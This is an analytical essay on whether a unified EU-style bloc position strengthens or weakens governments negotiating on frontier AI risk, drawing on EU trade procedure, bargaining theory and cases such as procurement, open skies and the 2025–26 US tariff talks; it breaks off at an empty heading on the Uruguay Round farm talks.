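# Does a unified bloc position help or hinder international coalitions on AI risk?

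## What a bloc position is and how to judge whether it helped

A bloc is a standing group of states that agree on a position among themselves before they negotiate with outsiders. The European Union (EU) is the main example. Its 27 member states have negotiated on trade as one party for decades, and they go to climate talks with an agreed position. Other groups of allied governments could do the same on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is unclear whether they should, because a common position can strengthen the governments that hold it but can also slow them down or put off the partners they need.

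The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiated for all the members at once in the trade talks that the EU concluded with India in January 2026 and with Australia in March, as Guerrieri explains in *European Trade Policy* (2026). By contrast, national leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* individually. When the President of the Republic of Finland published it on 21 September 2026, 22 leaders had signed, from eight EU countries and from others including Norway, Kenya and Singapore. The Commission's president signed alongside them.

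Those signatories formed a coalition, a group of states that join for one purpose, whether or not they belong to the same bloc. A bloc exists before the issue comes up and continues afterwards. It has its own rules for making decisions, and its members deal with each other on many other issues. A bloc can enter a coalition as a unit, some of its members can join without the rest, or the bloc can write a position first and then try to build a coalition around it.

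### Degrees of unity

Calls for a group of states to "speak with one voice" tend to run together four things that a bloc can have separately:

1. Shared goals. The members want roughly the same result, and each argues for it in its own words.
2. An agreed text. The members have settled a common position that all of them will defend towards outsiders, though several of them may still do the talking.
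3. A single negotiator. One person or body makes and receives offers for everybody, under instructions from the members (the mandate), which can be loose or tight.
4. A common vote. The members cast their votes the same way, or give them up for a single one.

The forms of unity listed above do not strictly build on one another. In the UN General Assembly, an EU representative may speak in debates, circulate documents and propose amendments, but only states can vote, so the EU has one speaker there and 27 votes. Blavoukos, Bourantonis and Galariotis (2017), in *In quest of a single European Union voice in the United Nations*, trace how that arrangement came about. Appointing a single negotiator does not guarantee an agreed text either, because the members may still disagree. A common vote can also leave a bloc with fewer votes. Meunier and Nicolaidis, in *The European Union as a Trade Power*,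 point out that formal European membership of the GATT, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, would have replaced the members' individual votes with one. That loss was mostly symbolic because the GATT worked by consensus, but it would matter in a body that counts votes.

*Speaking With a Single Voice* (da Conceição-Heldt and Meunier, 2017) defines a bloc's cohesiveness as the degree to which it arrives at a single message and delivers it "without members of the group breaking away and undermining the collective message". The book treats cohesiveness as the last of four conditions for acting as one, after authority from the bloc's members, some autonomy from them, and recognition from outsiders. The EU meets those conditions in trade. Allies with no common institutions mostly do not, so evidence from the EU describes a kind of unity that they would first have to build.

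### How the EU arrives at a position

The EU's scope for joint action depends on its legal authority, which it calls competence. In trade this authority is exclusive, because under the 1957 Treaty of Rome the members gave up the right to make their own trade deals. In environmental policy the EU and its members share authority, so both can be parties to the same climate treaty. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

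Frontier AI policy falls into more than one of these categories. A rule on what a company must test before it sells a model in Europe falls under single-market law, where the Union and its members share authority. Sharing intelligence about AI-assisted cyberattacks comes close to national security. The Union also has exclusive authority to conclude international agreements that may affect common EU rules, so its power to negotiate on AI grows as it legislates on AI.

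The procedure is most centralised in trade. The Commission recommends opening talks, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, authorises them and issues a mandate. According to the Council of the European Union's *EU trade agreements*, the mandate covers objectives, scope and sometimes time limits. The Commission then negotiates. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, it must consult a special committee appointed by the Council and report regularly to that committee and to the European Parliament. Once the Commission has a text, the Council decides whether to sign, the Parliament gives or withholds consent, and the Council concludes the agreement. Meunier and Nicolaidis describe this as delegation in two steps, first from individual member states to the Council, where they act collectively, and then from the Council to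 the Commission.

The Council of the European Union decides most trade agreements by qualified majority, which its *Qualified majority* defines as at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, and an abstention counts as a vote against. Foreign and security policy requires unanimity, so any member can block a decision by voting against it, but the Council's *How does the Council vote?* notes that abstaining does not block it. Some trade agreements also require unanimity, including those on cultural and audiovisual services that could endanger the Union's cultural and linguistic diversity.

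The boundaries between these regimes have moved, and members have fought over them. When services entered world trade talks in the 1980s and 1990s, several governments refused to leave such sensitive sectors to the Commission. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that the Community (the EU's forerunner) had sole authority over agreements on goods but shared it with the members on services and intellectual property. Later treaties widened the Community's, and then the Union's, sole authority. The division still shapes negotiations. The Commission proposed two agreements with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. One was a broad partnership, and the other was limited to trade and investment and could move faster because it fell within the Union's sole authority.

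### What counts as success

Whether a bloc's unified position helped in a negotiation depends on the measure used. The most obvious measure is whether the final text came closer to the members' wishes than it would have otherwise. Another is whether unity made any agreement at all more likely. A third is how many states joined the agreement and whether they include the ones whose conduct matters most.

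Academic work on the EU mostly uses the first of these yardsticks. Da Conceição-Heldt and Meunier define effectiveness as the ability to influence outcomes. Blavoukos and colleagues define it as attaining one's goals, and they separate it from efficiency (results relative to costs) and from performance, which also covers how an organisation chose its goals. The last distinction matters because a bloc that weakens its aims until every member can accept them, and then achieves them in full, counts as effective under this definition.

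These measures can conflict, as they did when the EU sought speaking rights at the UN that no other regional group had. When it first asked the General Assembly for them in 2010, opponents moved to postpone the matter and won by 76 votes to 71, with 26 abstentions. In May 2011 the EU returned with a reduced text that dropped the right to raise points of order and accepted a ban on co-sponsoring resolutions. This version passed by 180 votes to none, with two abstentions. The second text won much broader support, but it would rank as the worse one if judged only by how much of the original draft survived.

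For frontier AI, breadth probably deserves a lot of weight, because much of what has been proposed loses its value if the states that host the leading developers stay outside. The September call asks for mandatory testing of models before release, with independent evaluation, as well as common standards and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. It also asks for exploratory work on an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which Canada's prime minister published in November, commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, and to publishing non-sensitive test results in a comparable format. An incident-reporting system cannot warn anyone about an incident that a non-member keeps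 to itself. So a bloc could get all the wording it wanted and still fail at the task if that wording kept an important state from joining.

### What unity does to influence

European politicians have long assumed that unity brings influence. This assumption was one motive for the Lisbon Treaty, which extended the EU's powers in external policy when it took effect in 2009. Early academic studies made the same assumption. The collection edited by da Conceição-Heldt and Meunier tested it in fields from trade to foreign policy, and found that cohesiveness made the EU more effective in some negotiations, made no difference in others, and made it less effective in still others.

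The finding that the relation can be positive, negative or absent is modest on its own, because it covers every possibility. More usefully, Da Conceição-Heldt and Meunier explain the variation by the setting, meaning how much bargaining power each party holds and in which policy arena the talks take place. The EU has often spoken with one voice when dealing with its neighbours and got many of its norms adopted, but its record in global organisations is far more mixed. In her own contribution, which compares two sets of trade talks, Da Conceição-Heldt concludes that cohesiveness is not sufficient for success and that the balance of power between the parties matters just as much.

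The negative pattern is the least intuitive. Part of the reasoning goes back to the strategist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Robert Putnam, who argued that division at home can help a negotiator abroad. A negotiator who can point to an unruly member and say that it will never accept more has "tied hands", and gains bargaining strength from being visibly unable to concede. A bloc whose members agree on everything can't do this. But this argument is about disagreement behind a common position. It doesn't support the idea that members would do better by negotiating separately, and people who say that "disunity" helped mix up the two claims.

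Blavoukos and colleagues distinguish blocs by how their members came to agree. They call coherence genuine when the members' views were close to begin with, and generated when a common position came out of hard internal bargaining. Either kind of bloc can present one text and one speaker, but the two negotiate differently. A generated position is usually a package of trades at the lowest common denominator. If the negotiator gives away one element, the member that made a concession elsewhere to get it may reopen the whole deal. This makes the bloc inflexible, but it also makes "we cannot go further" believable, which helps when the bloc wants to block a change. Genuine coherence gives the negotiator more room to move, so it suits talks in which the other side is willing to deal, but the negotiator can't use internal divisions as a reason to refuse concessions.

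The evidence for this distinction is thin because it comes from one case, the UN resolution. Blavoukos and colleagues reconstructed the case from documents and 41 interviews with EU officials and with diplomats from member and non-member states. They argue that the EU could retreat and return with a weaker text because its members genuinely agreed, and that a hard-won compromise would most probably have been shelved. This is plausible, but agreement alone did not make the EU flexible. Its members agreed just as much in the summer of 2010, when the EU presented its first draft more or less as take it or leave it, and the EU used the flexibility their agreement allowed only after a defeat.

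### The comparison nobody can observe

All of these judgements are difficult because leverage is the ability to move an outcome towards what one wants, compared with what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The choice of comparison also matters. The alternative to a common EU position is usually 27 governments working in parallel, perhaps pressing the same demand, each with its own contacts and favours to call in, rather than one country acting alone. The European Commission makes the second comparison in *EU trade in the world*, where it claims that a united bloc has more negotiating power than any EU country on its own. That is very likely true, given the bloc's market of 450 million consumers. EU members cannot try working in parallel in trade, because they share one customs border and cannot set separate tariffs, but they can in AI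 diplomacy.

Comparing policy areas brings a different problem. The EU is usually united on trade and often does well there, while on foreign policy it is more often divided and achieves less. Unity may not explain the difference. Governments agree most easily where their interests are close, and an issue that splits the EU's members may well split other countries too. In that case, the difficulty of the issue causes both the disunity and the failure, and imposing a common position would fix neither. The EU also has the most to offer in trade, so its better results there may partly reflect its bargaining power.

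Guerrieri's argument shows how hard these things are to separate. He cites the EU's trade agreements with Mercosur, India and Australia as evidence that "institutional integration generates political capacity". In his view, the EU succeeds in trade because its treaties give it clear powers and workable procedures. He may be right, but all three cases are successes, and some were slow (the Australian deal took eight years). A fair test would also include talks in which the same centralised procedure produced no agreement, and talks in which a looser one worked just as well.

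Researchers have partial remedies. Da Conceição-Heldt and Meunier ask what cohesiveness adds "given a constant set of power and interests", which is the right question even though no negotiation holds power and interests constant. Following one bloc over time is a partial solution. In the UN case, the EU spoke with one voice in both rounds, so unity cannot explain why it lost in 2010 and won in 2011. But several other things changed between the rounds. The EU made concessions and consulted the whole UN membership, and its new diplomatic service, established only in July 2010, was fully at work by the second round. *One mandate, many voices?* (Jagdhuber and Kaunert, 2017) proposes analysing multilateral conferences issue by issue. Comparing issues within a single conference keeps the partners and the setting the same, although some issues are harder than others.

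Judging whether a bloc position helped therefore depends heavily on a detailed record of who changed course and why. The vote count from September 2010, for example, records the EU's defeat but not the reasons for it. According to the speeches, the opponents saw merit in parts of the EU's draft and voted to postpone it largely because the EU had consulted some states and not others.

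## When joining forces raises bargaining power and when it lowers it

The usual argument for a common position is that a larger group has more bargaining power. Meunier and Nicolaïdis (2006) argue in *The European Union as a conflicted trade power* that negotiating trade through one agent has "obviously magnified the power of the EU member states". That may well be right for trade, but in some settings negotiators who join forces get less than they would have got separately, even when they agree on everything.

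### One example with two answers

Suppose A and B, the two members of a bloc, are negotiating with an outsider. Cooperation would produce a gain worth 1, which the parties can divide however they like. Without a deal, nobody gets anything.

How much the members can expect to get depends on how many of them the outsider needs. If the outsider needs only one, A and B are rivals. If A asks for 0.4, B can offer the same thing for 0.3, and A can respond with 0.2. They can keep undercutting each other until whoever wins the deal gets almost nothing. If A and B agree to negotiate only as a pair, the outsider has nobody else to turn to. The pair and the outsider then need each other equally, and an equal split gives the pair 1/2, or 1/4 for each member.

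If the outsider needs both members, it can't play one off against the other, because A's agreement is worth nothing without B's. Any of the three parties can block the deal, so an equal split gives each of them 1/3, and A and B together get 2/3. If A and B appoint a common negotiator, the split is between only two parties, and the pair gets 1/2. Each member's share falls from 1/3 to 1/4, even though the project hasn't changed.

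| | A and B negotiate separately | A and B negotiate as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider needs only one member | nearly 0 together | 1/2 together |
| Outsider needs both members | 2/3 together | 1/2 together |

The equal splits come from the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool that selects the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains. If the parties are identical and get nothing without a deal, each receives an equal share of the gain, however many parties there are.

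Most real cases lie between needing one member and needing all of them. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models a firm that must reach agreements with two groups of workers. The groups form a joint union if the firm can substitute one for the other, and separate unions if it needs both together. *Buyers' Alliances for Bargaining Power* (Chae and Heidhues, 2003) summarises the reasoning behind such results. Each group bargains as if the firm had already settled with the other, so the group and the firm divide only the value that their agreement adds.

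It is easy to put numbers on this. Let x be the value of a deal that includes only one member, while a deal with both is still worth 1. Each member then adds 1 − x and gets half of it, so separate members get 1 − x between them. A united pair gets 1/2. Joining forces therefore pays when x is greater than 1/2. If one member alone can deliver 80% of the value, separate members get 0.2 together and should unite. If one member can deliver only 30%, they get 0.7 together and should stay apart. (This rule is harder on the outsider than the equal three-way split, and leaves it nothing at all when x is zero, but it points in the same direction.)

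Joining forces on AI can either raise or lower governments' bargaining power. A company that wants to build one data centre in Europe needs only one host country, so governments that compete for it separately may give up conditions they would have liked to impose. But if a system for reporting AI incidents is worth little unless every major state joins, each government's consent is valuable on its own, and pooling those consents could let outsiders secure them with fewer concessions.

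### The joint-bargaining paradox and its limits

The loss that A and B suffer when the outsider needs both of them is an instance of the joint-bargaining paradox, which the economist John Harsanyi described in a 1977 book on rational behaviour and bargaining. The paradox is that an individual can be worse off bargaining as a member of a group than alone, as Vidal-Puga (2005) restates it in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*. One explanation is that members who merge give up separate "rights to talk", so A and B go from being two of the three voices at the table to being one of two.

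The example produces this result only under strong assumptions. The gain must require everyone's consent, and its size must be fixed and known. Each party must carry the same weight, however many members it represents. The pair must also act as a single player, so that neither member can hold out individually. Later work has mostly challenged the last two assumptions.

In Vidal-Puga's model, the parties make proposals, and a lottery decides whose proposal the others must accept or reject. An earlier version gave every group the same chance of winning, whatever its size. The revised version makes a group's chance proportional to its membership, so a pair facing one outsider has its proposal chosen two times in three. Applied to the example above, this rule gives the pair 2/3 again, so joining forces neither helps nor hurts. Vidal-Puga applies the rule to a different three-player case, in which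 private information prevents two of the players from gaining anything by cooperating on their own. There, whether joining helps those two depends on how the lottery counts them, though the differences are small. Each one's payoff falls from 109/96 to 108/96 if they count as one party, and rises to 112/96 if they count as two.

In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) derive a family of solutions in which the bargaining power of a group with c members is proportional to c^α, where α is zero or more. If shares follow power, a pair facing one outsider gets 2^α/(2^α + 1) of the gain. With α = 0 the pair gets 1/2, and the paradox holds fully. With α = 1 it gets 2/3, and the paradox disappears. With α = 2 it gets 4/5, so the pair gains by uniting even though the outsider needs both members. Their general requirements for a sensible solution do not settle which value of α is right.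 The right value depends on the forum. Governments that agree on a text but keep their own seats, speaking time and votes hold on to much of what Harsanyi's negotiators give up, while governments that send one delegate to a small meeting may not.

*Group bargaining* (Sethi and Yoo, 2024) uses a related model that is closer to diplomacy, in which two groups negotiate over a fixed gain and must each ratify the result internally. A group's total share does not depend on its size. It rises with the majority the group requires for ratification and falls when the group gives a few delegates its influence over proposals, because the members left out will accept less. So a big bloc may get some of its strength from being hard to satisfy, which is again Schelling's point about tied hands.

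The paradox also depends on the assumption that a group must act as a single player. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* cites an earlier result, with Naoki Watanabe, for players dividing a dollar. If members can sign a binding contract to share their winnings and still bargain individually, forming a group leaves the outcome unchanged. Imai then considers two members who value each extra unit of money less than the one before, facing an outsider who does not. Bargaining separately, the two get a total of 1/2 of the money, while a single representative gets them only 1/3. But a well-designed sharing contract can make one member a much tougher bargainer and raise the pair's total above what they would get separately. The paradox therefore applies mainly to groups that bargain through a single negotiator, with no separate voices.

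Uniting can also help for reasons unrelated to the number of parties negotiating. Chae and Heidhues consider buyers in separate markets, each negotiating with its own supplier. If the buyers are risk-averse, an alliance can help them because they share the loss from any breakdown, which makes each of them bargain more boldly. Bolder bargaining can also backfire. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (2023) models a group that makes offers to an outsider whose resolve it doesn't know. Every member prefers more aggressive offers than it would make alone, because a tough offer reveals how determined the outsider is and so reduces the members' disagreements over strategy. But tough offers also raise the risk that the talks fail and the gain from a deal is lost.

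Experiments on these questions are rarer than models. Berninghaus, Güth and Keser (1999), in *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, had 144 students play 20 rounds each in groups of three. Two of the players could each bargain with the third over 97 units, or merge, bargain over 194 and share their winnings equally. One of the two had a better fallback if talks failed, and in theory that player would lose by merging. About half of the votes cast by these stronger players favoured merging anyway, and the pairs bargained collectively 40% of the time. Collective bargaining reduced the third player's earnings but had no significant effect on the pair's, which shows that a united front can hurt the other side without reliably benefiting its own members. The experiment doesn't test Harsanyi's paradox, because the two sums were independent and the third player could settle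 with one partner without the other.

### Divide and rule in procurement and aviation

An outsider that expects a united bloc to drive a harder bargain can offer its members separate deals. The United States tried this twice with the European Community in the 1990s, with opposite results, and Meunier's *What Single Voice?* reconstructs both episodes.

The dispute over public procurement began with a 1990 European Community law that opened public contracts in water, energy, transport and telecommunications to competition across the Community's internal borders. One article, the "reciprocity clause", gave European producers a mandatory 3% price preference and let public buyers reject offers in which less than half the value came from the Community. The Commission wanted the clause partly as something to trade away in negotiations with the United States, whose Buy American Act of 1933 gave American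 products a price preference of 6% to 12% in federal purchases. The Community would drop the clause once the two sides had an agreement.

The United States responded by threatening sanctions in February 1992 and again a year later. In April 1993 the two sides reached a partial deal. The Community agreed not to apply its clause in certain cases, mostly electrical equipment. The United States agreed to stop discriminating against European bids at five federal electrical utilities and the Tennessee Valley Authority, and to start a process meant to end Buy American rules below the federal level. Most other sectors remained in dispute, so each side imposed limited sanctions on the other.

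The United States then tried to split the members. In June 1993 it emerged that Germany had made its own telecommunications deal with the United States. Germany cited a 1954 treaty between the two countries and agreed to ignore the European preference, and the deal freed German and American suppliers from the sanctions. US officials deliberately publicised the deal. The Commission called it illegal and threatened to take Germany to court, and the Community carried on as though it were void.

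In the final agreement, reached in April 1994, the United States accepted several of the Community's original demands, and the Community withdrew its concessions on telecommunications, the main American objective. Meunier argues that the voting rule was decisive. Germany had opposed the reciprocity clause from the start, and the Americans had won it over to their side. But procurement fell under qualified majority voting, so Germany alone could neither block the clause nor remove it.

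European governments had no common position on aviation. Since 1944, governments had regulated international flights through thousands of bilateral agreements covering routes, capacity and fares. After deregulating its own airlines in 1978, the United States promoted "open skies" agreements that would lift most of these limits. France, Germany and Britain resisted because their national carriers had a lot of transatlantic business to lose. The European Commission claimed the right to negotiate for all member states, but most of them refused.

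US negotiators therefore started with the small countries. Carriers such as KLM in the Netherlands and Sabena in Belgium had almost no domestic market and needed long-distance routes. The Netherlands signed a deal in September 1992, and the Americans expected such deals to put pressure on the larger states to follow. In February 1995 the transport commissioner, Neil Kinnock, asked six more small states not to sign and threatened them with legal action. In June 1996, over British opposition, ministers finally let the Commission negotiate with Washington, but only on secondary matters such as reservation systems and ownership restrictions. It needed a new mandate to discuss traffic rights, the main issue. By October 1998 the Commission had referred eight members to the European Court of Justice over their bilateral deals.

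The United States got open access to several European markets and a stronger position for any later talks with the whole Community. The small states got the access their airlines wanted. The large states lost much of their ability to preserve the old system. The Court ruled in 2002 that parts of the bilateral deals broke European law, and members gave the Commission a full mandate the following year. The agreement the EU and the United States signed in 2007 let European airlines fly to America from any EU city. But it did not open domestic American routes to them, and it kept the US limit on foreign ownership of airlines.

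Meunier regards open skies as a clear case in which the lack of a single position helped the other side, and attributes the contrast with procurement to the Community's internal rules. The worked example suggests another reason. A passenger flying from Chicago to Frankfurt can change planes in Amsterdam, so Dutch landing rights partly replace German ones and the outsider needs agreements with only some of the members. For a telecommunications supplier, a German contract is a much poorer substitute for a French one. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations, and both may be true.

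It also matters whose interests count as Europe's. Meunier measures the bloc's power by what its opponent fails to obtain, so the Dutch agreement counts as a European loss, though the Dutch government presumably saw it as a success. Meunier also suggests that the bilateral agreements would not have happened if the Commission had been the sole negotiator, because three big members opposed them. That is an argument for letting willing members go first if the aim is to spread a policy widely. A state that wanted partners for AI safety testing could sign up the most interested governments without waiting for the bloc, as the Americans did in aviation.

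### Evenly matched opponents

In the procurement and open skies negotiations, the Community faced the United States, which was at least as strong. *When speaking with a single voice isn't enough* (da Conceição-Heldt, 2014) compares two trade negotiations in which the EU was highly cohesive but its relative power differed. The EU was much stronger than Mexico and was very effective in their negotiations. In the Doha round, the world trade talks that began in 2001, it faced opponents of comparable power, and its cohesion was not enough to make it effective.

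The comparison shows that unity can fall short, but it is weaker evidence of what unity contributes. The EU was cohesive in both cases, so something else must explain the difference in outcome, and a divided EU might also have done well against Mexico. The cases also differ in more than power, since the talks with Mexico involved two parties and the other talks needed a consensus among all members of the World Trade Organization. Still, the finding is a reason to temper expectations about AI, because the governments a European position would most need to move, in Washington and Beijing, have more bargaining power than Mexico did.

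### The tariff talks of 2025 and 2026

Recent US tariff negotiations allow a rough comparison between bargaining as a bloc and bargaining alone. In April 2025 President Trump announced separate tariff rates for most US trading partners. Over the following months, the EU negotiated with his administration over tariffs as a bloc, while the United Kingdom, Japan and Switzerland each negotiated alone.

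| Partner | US goods trade balance with partner, 2024 | Highest rate announced or threatened, April to August 2025* | General rate agreed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | surplus of about $12 billion | 10% | 10% (May) |
| Japan | deficit of about $68 billion | 25% | 15% (July) |
| European Union | deficit of about $236 billion | 30% | 15% (July) |
| Switzerland | deficit of about $38 billion | 39% | 15% (November) |

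*Leaving aside a 50% rate that Trump briefly threatened against the EU in May.

The EU got the same general US tariff rate as Japan and Switzerland, and a worse one than Britain, which had left the bloc five years earlier. The rates alone don't give a full comparison, because each partner also made different concessions. Japan promised $550 billion of investment in the United States, and Swiss companies pledged $200 billion. The EU agreed to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods and announced that it intended to buy $750 billion of US energy, while its companies were expected to invest another $600 billion. Britain opened its market further to American beef and ethanol. Swiss goods also faced a 39% tariff for about three months before the rate was reduced. The EU's size may have helped it avoid treatment that harsh, but it did not get the EU a better general rate.

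Trade balances explain a good deal of this. In April 2025 the administration calculated its opening tariff rates by dividing the US goods deficit with each partner by US imports from that partner and halving the result, with a floor of 10%. It used the same formula for blocs and single countries. The final rates still depend on the direction of the imbalance, with 10% for the one partner that bought more goods from the US than it sold to it and 15% for the three that sold more than they bought. But the size of the imbalance can't explain why those three, which started at very different rates, all ended up at the same one.

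Another explanation is that Europe needed American protection. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, defended the deal in July 2025 partly on the grounds that security and Ukraine were at stake as well as trade. The need for protection probably helps explain why the EU never carried out its threat to retaliate, but it explains the tariff rate less well. Britain and Japan also rely on the United States for defence, yet they got different rates from each other, and neutral Switzerland ended up with the same rate as the EU.

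Division among the members is the explanation most relevant to unity. The EU had one negotiator and a shared legal procedure, but its governments disagreed about how hard to fight. All of them except Hungary approved countermeasures on €93 billion of American goods, and the EU suspended these after the deal. France's prime minister, François Bayrou, called the outcome a submission, while Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, welcomed it for avoiding an escalation. When some members are impatient to settle, the other side learns that the bloc will probably concede more, so this kind of division doesn't strengthen a negotiator the way firm limits on concessions can. Division may have weakened the EU, but Japan and Switzerland each negotiated as a single government and also got 15%, so avoiding such division evidently didn't guarantee a better deal.

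In the worked example, both sides get nothing if talks fail. But if the EU's 2025 trade talks with the United States had failed, the EU would have faced a 30% tariff. Its negotiators could offset that weakness only by making the United States expect a comparable loss. A common position makes such a threat larger only if the members are willing to carry it out.

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court complicated this comparison by ruling that the emergency law behind the country-by-country tariffs did not authorise tariffs. Trump replaced them with a temporary 10% global tariff, which removed most of the differences between the rates the four partners had negotiated. Tariffs on cars and steel rested on another law and stayed in force, so the car rates in the deals still mattered. Lawsuits by American importers and states had changed the general rate more than any foreign negotiator had.

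The EU went ahead with its side of the deal anyway. Implementation had stalled after Trump's threats to Greenland and the court's ruling, but The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026) reports that member states gave their final approval on 25 June 2026. This was eleven months after the original handshake agreement and nine days before Trump's deadline. Euronews' *EU pushes US to exempt €150 billion worth of EU goods* (2026) reports that the EU was still seeking more concessions in mid-July.

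When the temporary tariff expired on 24 July, the Trump administration imposed new duties of 10% and 12.5% on 60 trading partners, accusing them of lax enforcement of bans on forced labour (Cyprus Mail, *Trump imposes new tariffs on EU, China and 58 other trade partners*, 2026). The EU got the lower rate, which the Commission called "all-inclusive" (The Irish Times, *Donald Trump’s new 10 per cent tariff on EU will be ‘all-inclusive’*, 2026). In the 2025 deal, that term meant that the ordinary customs duty counted towards the agreed rate. *EU Welcomes New US Tariffs, Says Measures Match Bilateral Trade Deal* (Pandey, 2026) lists aircraft parts, generic medicines, cork and diamonds among the products exempt from the additional duties. So the deal may have given the EU some predictability when the legal basis changed, though China was also among the 60 partners and the United States chose the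 new rates on its own.

Comparing the EU with the three single countries also doesn't show how the EU's own members would have fared separately. In 2024 the United States had a goods surplus of about $55 billion with the Netherlands and a deficit of about $87 billion with Ireland. Under the April 2025 formula, the Dutch would have started at 10% and the Irish at around 40%. The US surplus with the Netherlands is inflated by goods that pass through Rotterdam on their way to other countries, and nobody knows where separate talks would have ended. But the common rate probably protected some members at the expense of others, which an average for the whole bloc hides.

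## How internal voting rules create strength or rigidity

When members want different things, the bloc's voting rule largely determines whose wishes the common position reflects. If every member can block a position, the most reluctant government limits how far the bloc can go, whereas a large-majority rule lets the others outvote that government. A different voting rule can therefore change the position that outsiders have to negotiate with, even if no member has changed its mind.

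### Tied hands and win-sets

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrated tied hands with the sale of a house. A buyer would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to them, and a seller who knows this can hold out for more. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

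This works only if the seller knows about the bet and can't pay the third party to cancel it. If the seller has made a similar commitment to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale. Schelling applied the same reasoning to governments. A US administration free to get the best deal it can may concede a lot, because its partners expect it to give way rather than end the talks. Its position is much firmer if a law limits what it can offer and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change that law. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls having the idea as a graduate student and then seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Political scientists now call it the Schelling conjecture.

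In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each has to get the result accepted at home. A negotiator's win-set is the set of all deals that would win approval at home in a yes-or-no vote. The vote need not be formal. For example, if a government agrees to an austerity programme and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has in effect failed.

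A smaller win-set can get a government a better deal, but it can also make a deal impossible. Suppose two governments are dividing 100 units. The first government's parliament will approve any deal that gives it at least 30, and the second's requires at least 40. The first government's share can then be anywhere from 30 to 60. If its parliament raises the minimum to 50, the range shrinks to 50–60, which is entirely to the first government's advantage. If the minimum rises to 65, the win-sets no longer overlap and no deal is possible.

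A small win-set also raises the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a negotiator makes a promise in good faith and then can't get it approved. American negotiators have often used this risk to their advantage. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

### Meunier's model

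The European Union adds a level to this game, between national politics and the talks with outsiders. Meunier modelled the effects in 2000, using three variables. One is the voting rule. Another is how much freedom the members give their negotiator, which has three parts:

- Flexibility is how loose the negotiator's instructions are.
- Autonomy is how far the negotiator can work without the members supervising the talks.
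- Authority is how reliably the negotiator can promise that the members will accept the result.

The remaining variable is whether the bloc defends its own policy (a conservative case) or asks an outsider to change theirs (a reformist case).

Suppose an outsider wants a three-member bloc to cut its farm subsidies by 10, on a scale where 0 is the current level and higher numbers are deeper cuts. The three members prefer cuts of 2, 5 and 7. Under unanimity, the member that prefers 2 refuses to go further, and the other two settle for 2 because they prefer it to no cut. Under majority voting, the members that prefer 5 and 7 can outvote the member that prefers 2, and the bloc cuts by 5.

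Now suppose the bloc wants the outsider to cut its own subsidies, and the outsider will cut them by only 1. The bloc asks for a cut of 2 under unanimity or 5 under majority voting. But the outsider controls its own policy, so it cuts by 1 in both cases.

| | Result under unanimity | Result under majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative case: outsider at 10 wants the bloc to change | 2 | 5 |
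| Reformist case: bloc wants an outsider at 1 to change | 1 | 1 |

Unity strengthens a bloc's refusals more than its demands. A bloc defending its own policy keeps that policy if talks fail, so a believable refusal is powerful. But when the bloc wants the other side to change, failure leaves the other side's policy in place, and the bloc's inability to make concessions doesn't alter that. This matters for AI if the main aim is to change what other states do.

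The bloc can avoid this result if it can make failure worse for the outsider, as the Community did over public procurement. If a threat of retaliation makes the outsider willing to cut by up to 4, a bloc that needs unanimity still asks for only 2, while one that votes by majority can get 4. Meunier notes that retaliation reverses the usual pattern, so that majority voting strengthens the bloc and the outsider would prefer the bloc to need unanimity.

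The negotiator's freedom matters in a similar way. In a conservative case, where the bloc's own policy is at stake, tight instructions and constant supervision make it believable that the bloc's offer is final. In a reformist case, they let the member closest to the outsider's view hold back the bloc's demands. A freer negotiator is more likely to reach a deal in both cases, but concedes more in the conservative one.

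Meunier judges the bloc by how little the outsider obtains, so in the conservative case a result of 2 under unanimity counts as stronger than a result of 5. But the three members wanted 2, 5 and 7, so only the most reluctant member does better under unanimity. A result of 2 leaves them 0, 3 and 5 units from what they wanted, while a result of 5 leaves them 3, 0 and 2 units away. If they had been free to make separate deals with the outsider, each could have settled at the level it wanted. A bloc that requires unanimity can therefore reduce the change that a wider coalition achieves, even when most of the bloc's members favour that change.

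### The price in failed deals

A veto also makes a deal less likely to survive. If each of 27 members has an independent 2% chance of vetoing an agreement, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^27, or about 58%. The agreement would survive 76% of the time if each member's chance were 1%, and 25% if it were 5%. Under qualified majority voting, where blocking takes at least four states, an agreement that each member has a 2% chance of opposing would survive more than 99% of the time.

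The 58% figure is probably too pessimistic for a real bloc whose members each have a 2% chance of objecting. Governments often object to the same thing, so vetoes are concentrated in fewer agreements. Negotiators also remove terms they expect a member to reject, and a government that objects alone faces a lot of pressure to give in. Still, the calculation shows how small individual risks add up in a large bloc.

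These risks also affect how outsiders behave. Suppose an agreement would be worth 100 to an outsider, but negotiating it would use up political capital worth 60. If the agreement has only a 58% chance of surviving, its expected value is 58, so the attempt isn't worth making. Putnam adds that a partner who doubts a deal will be ratified will ask for more in return, and so has an incentive to exaggerate those doubts.

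### The Uruguay Round farm talks

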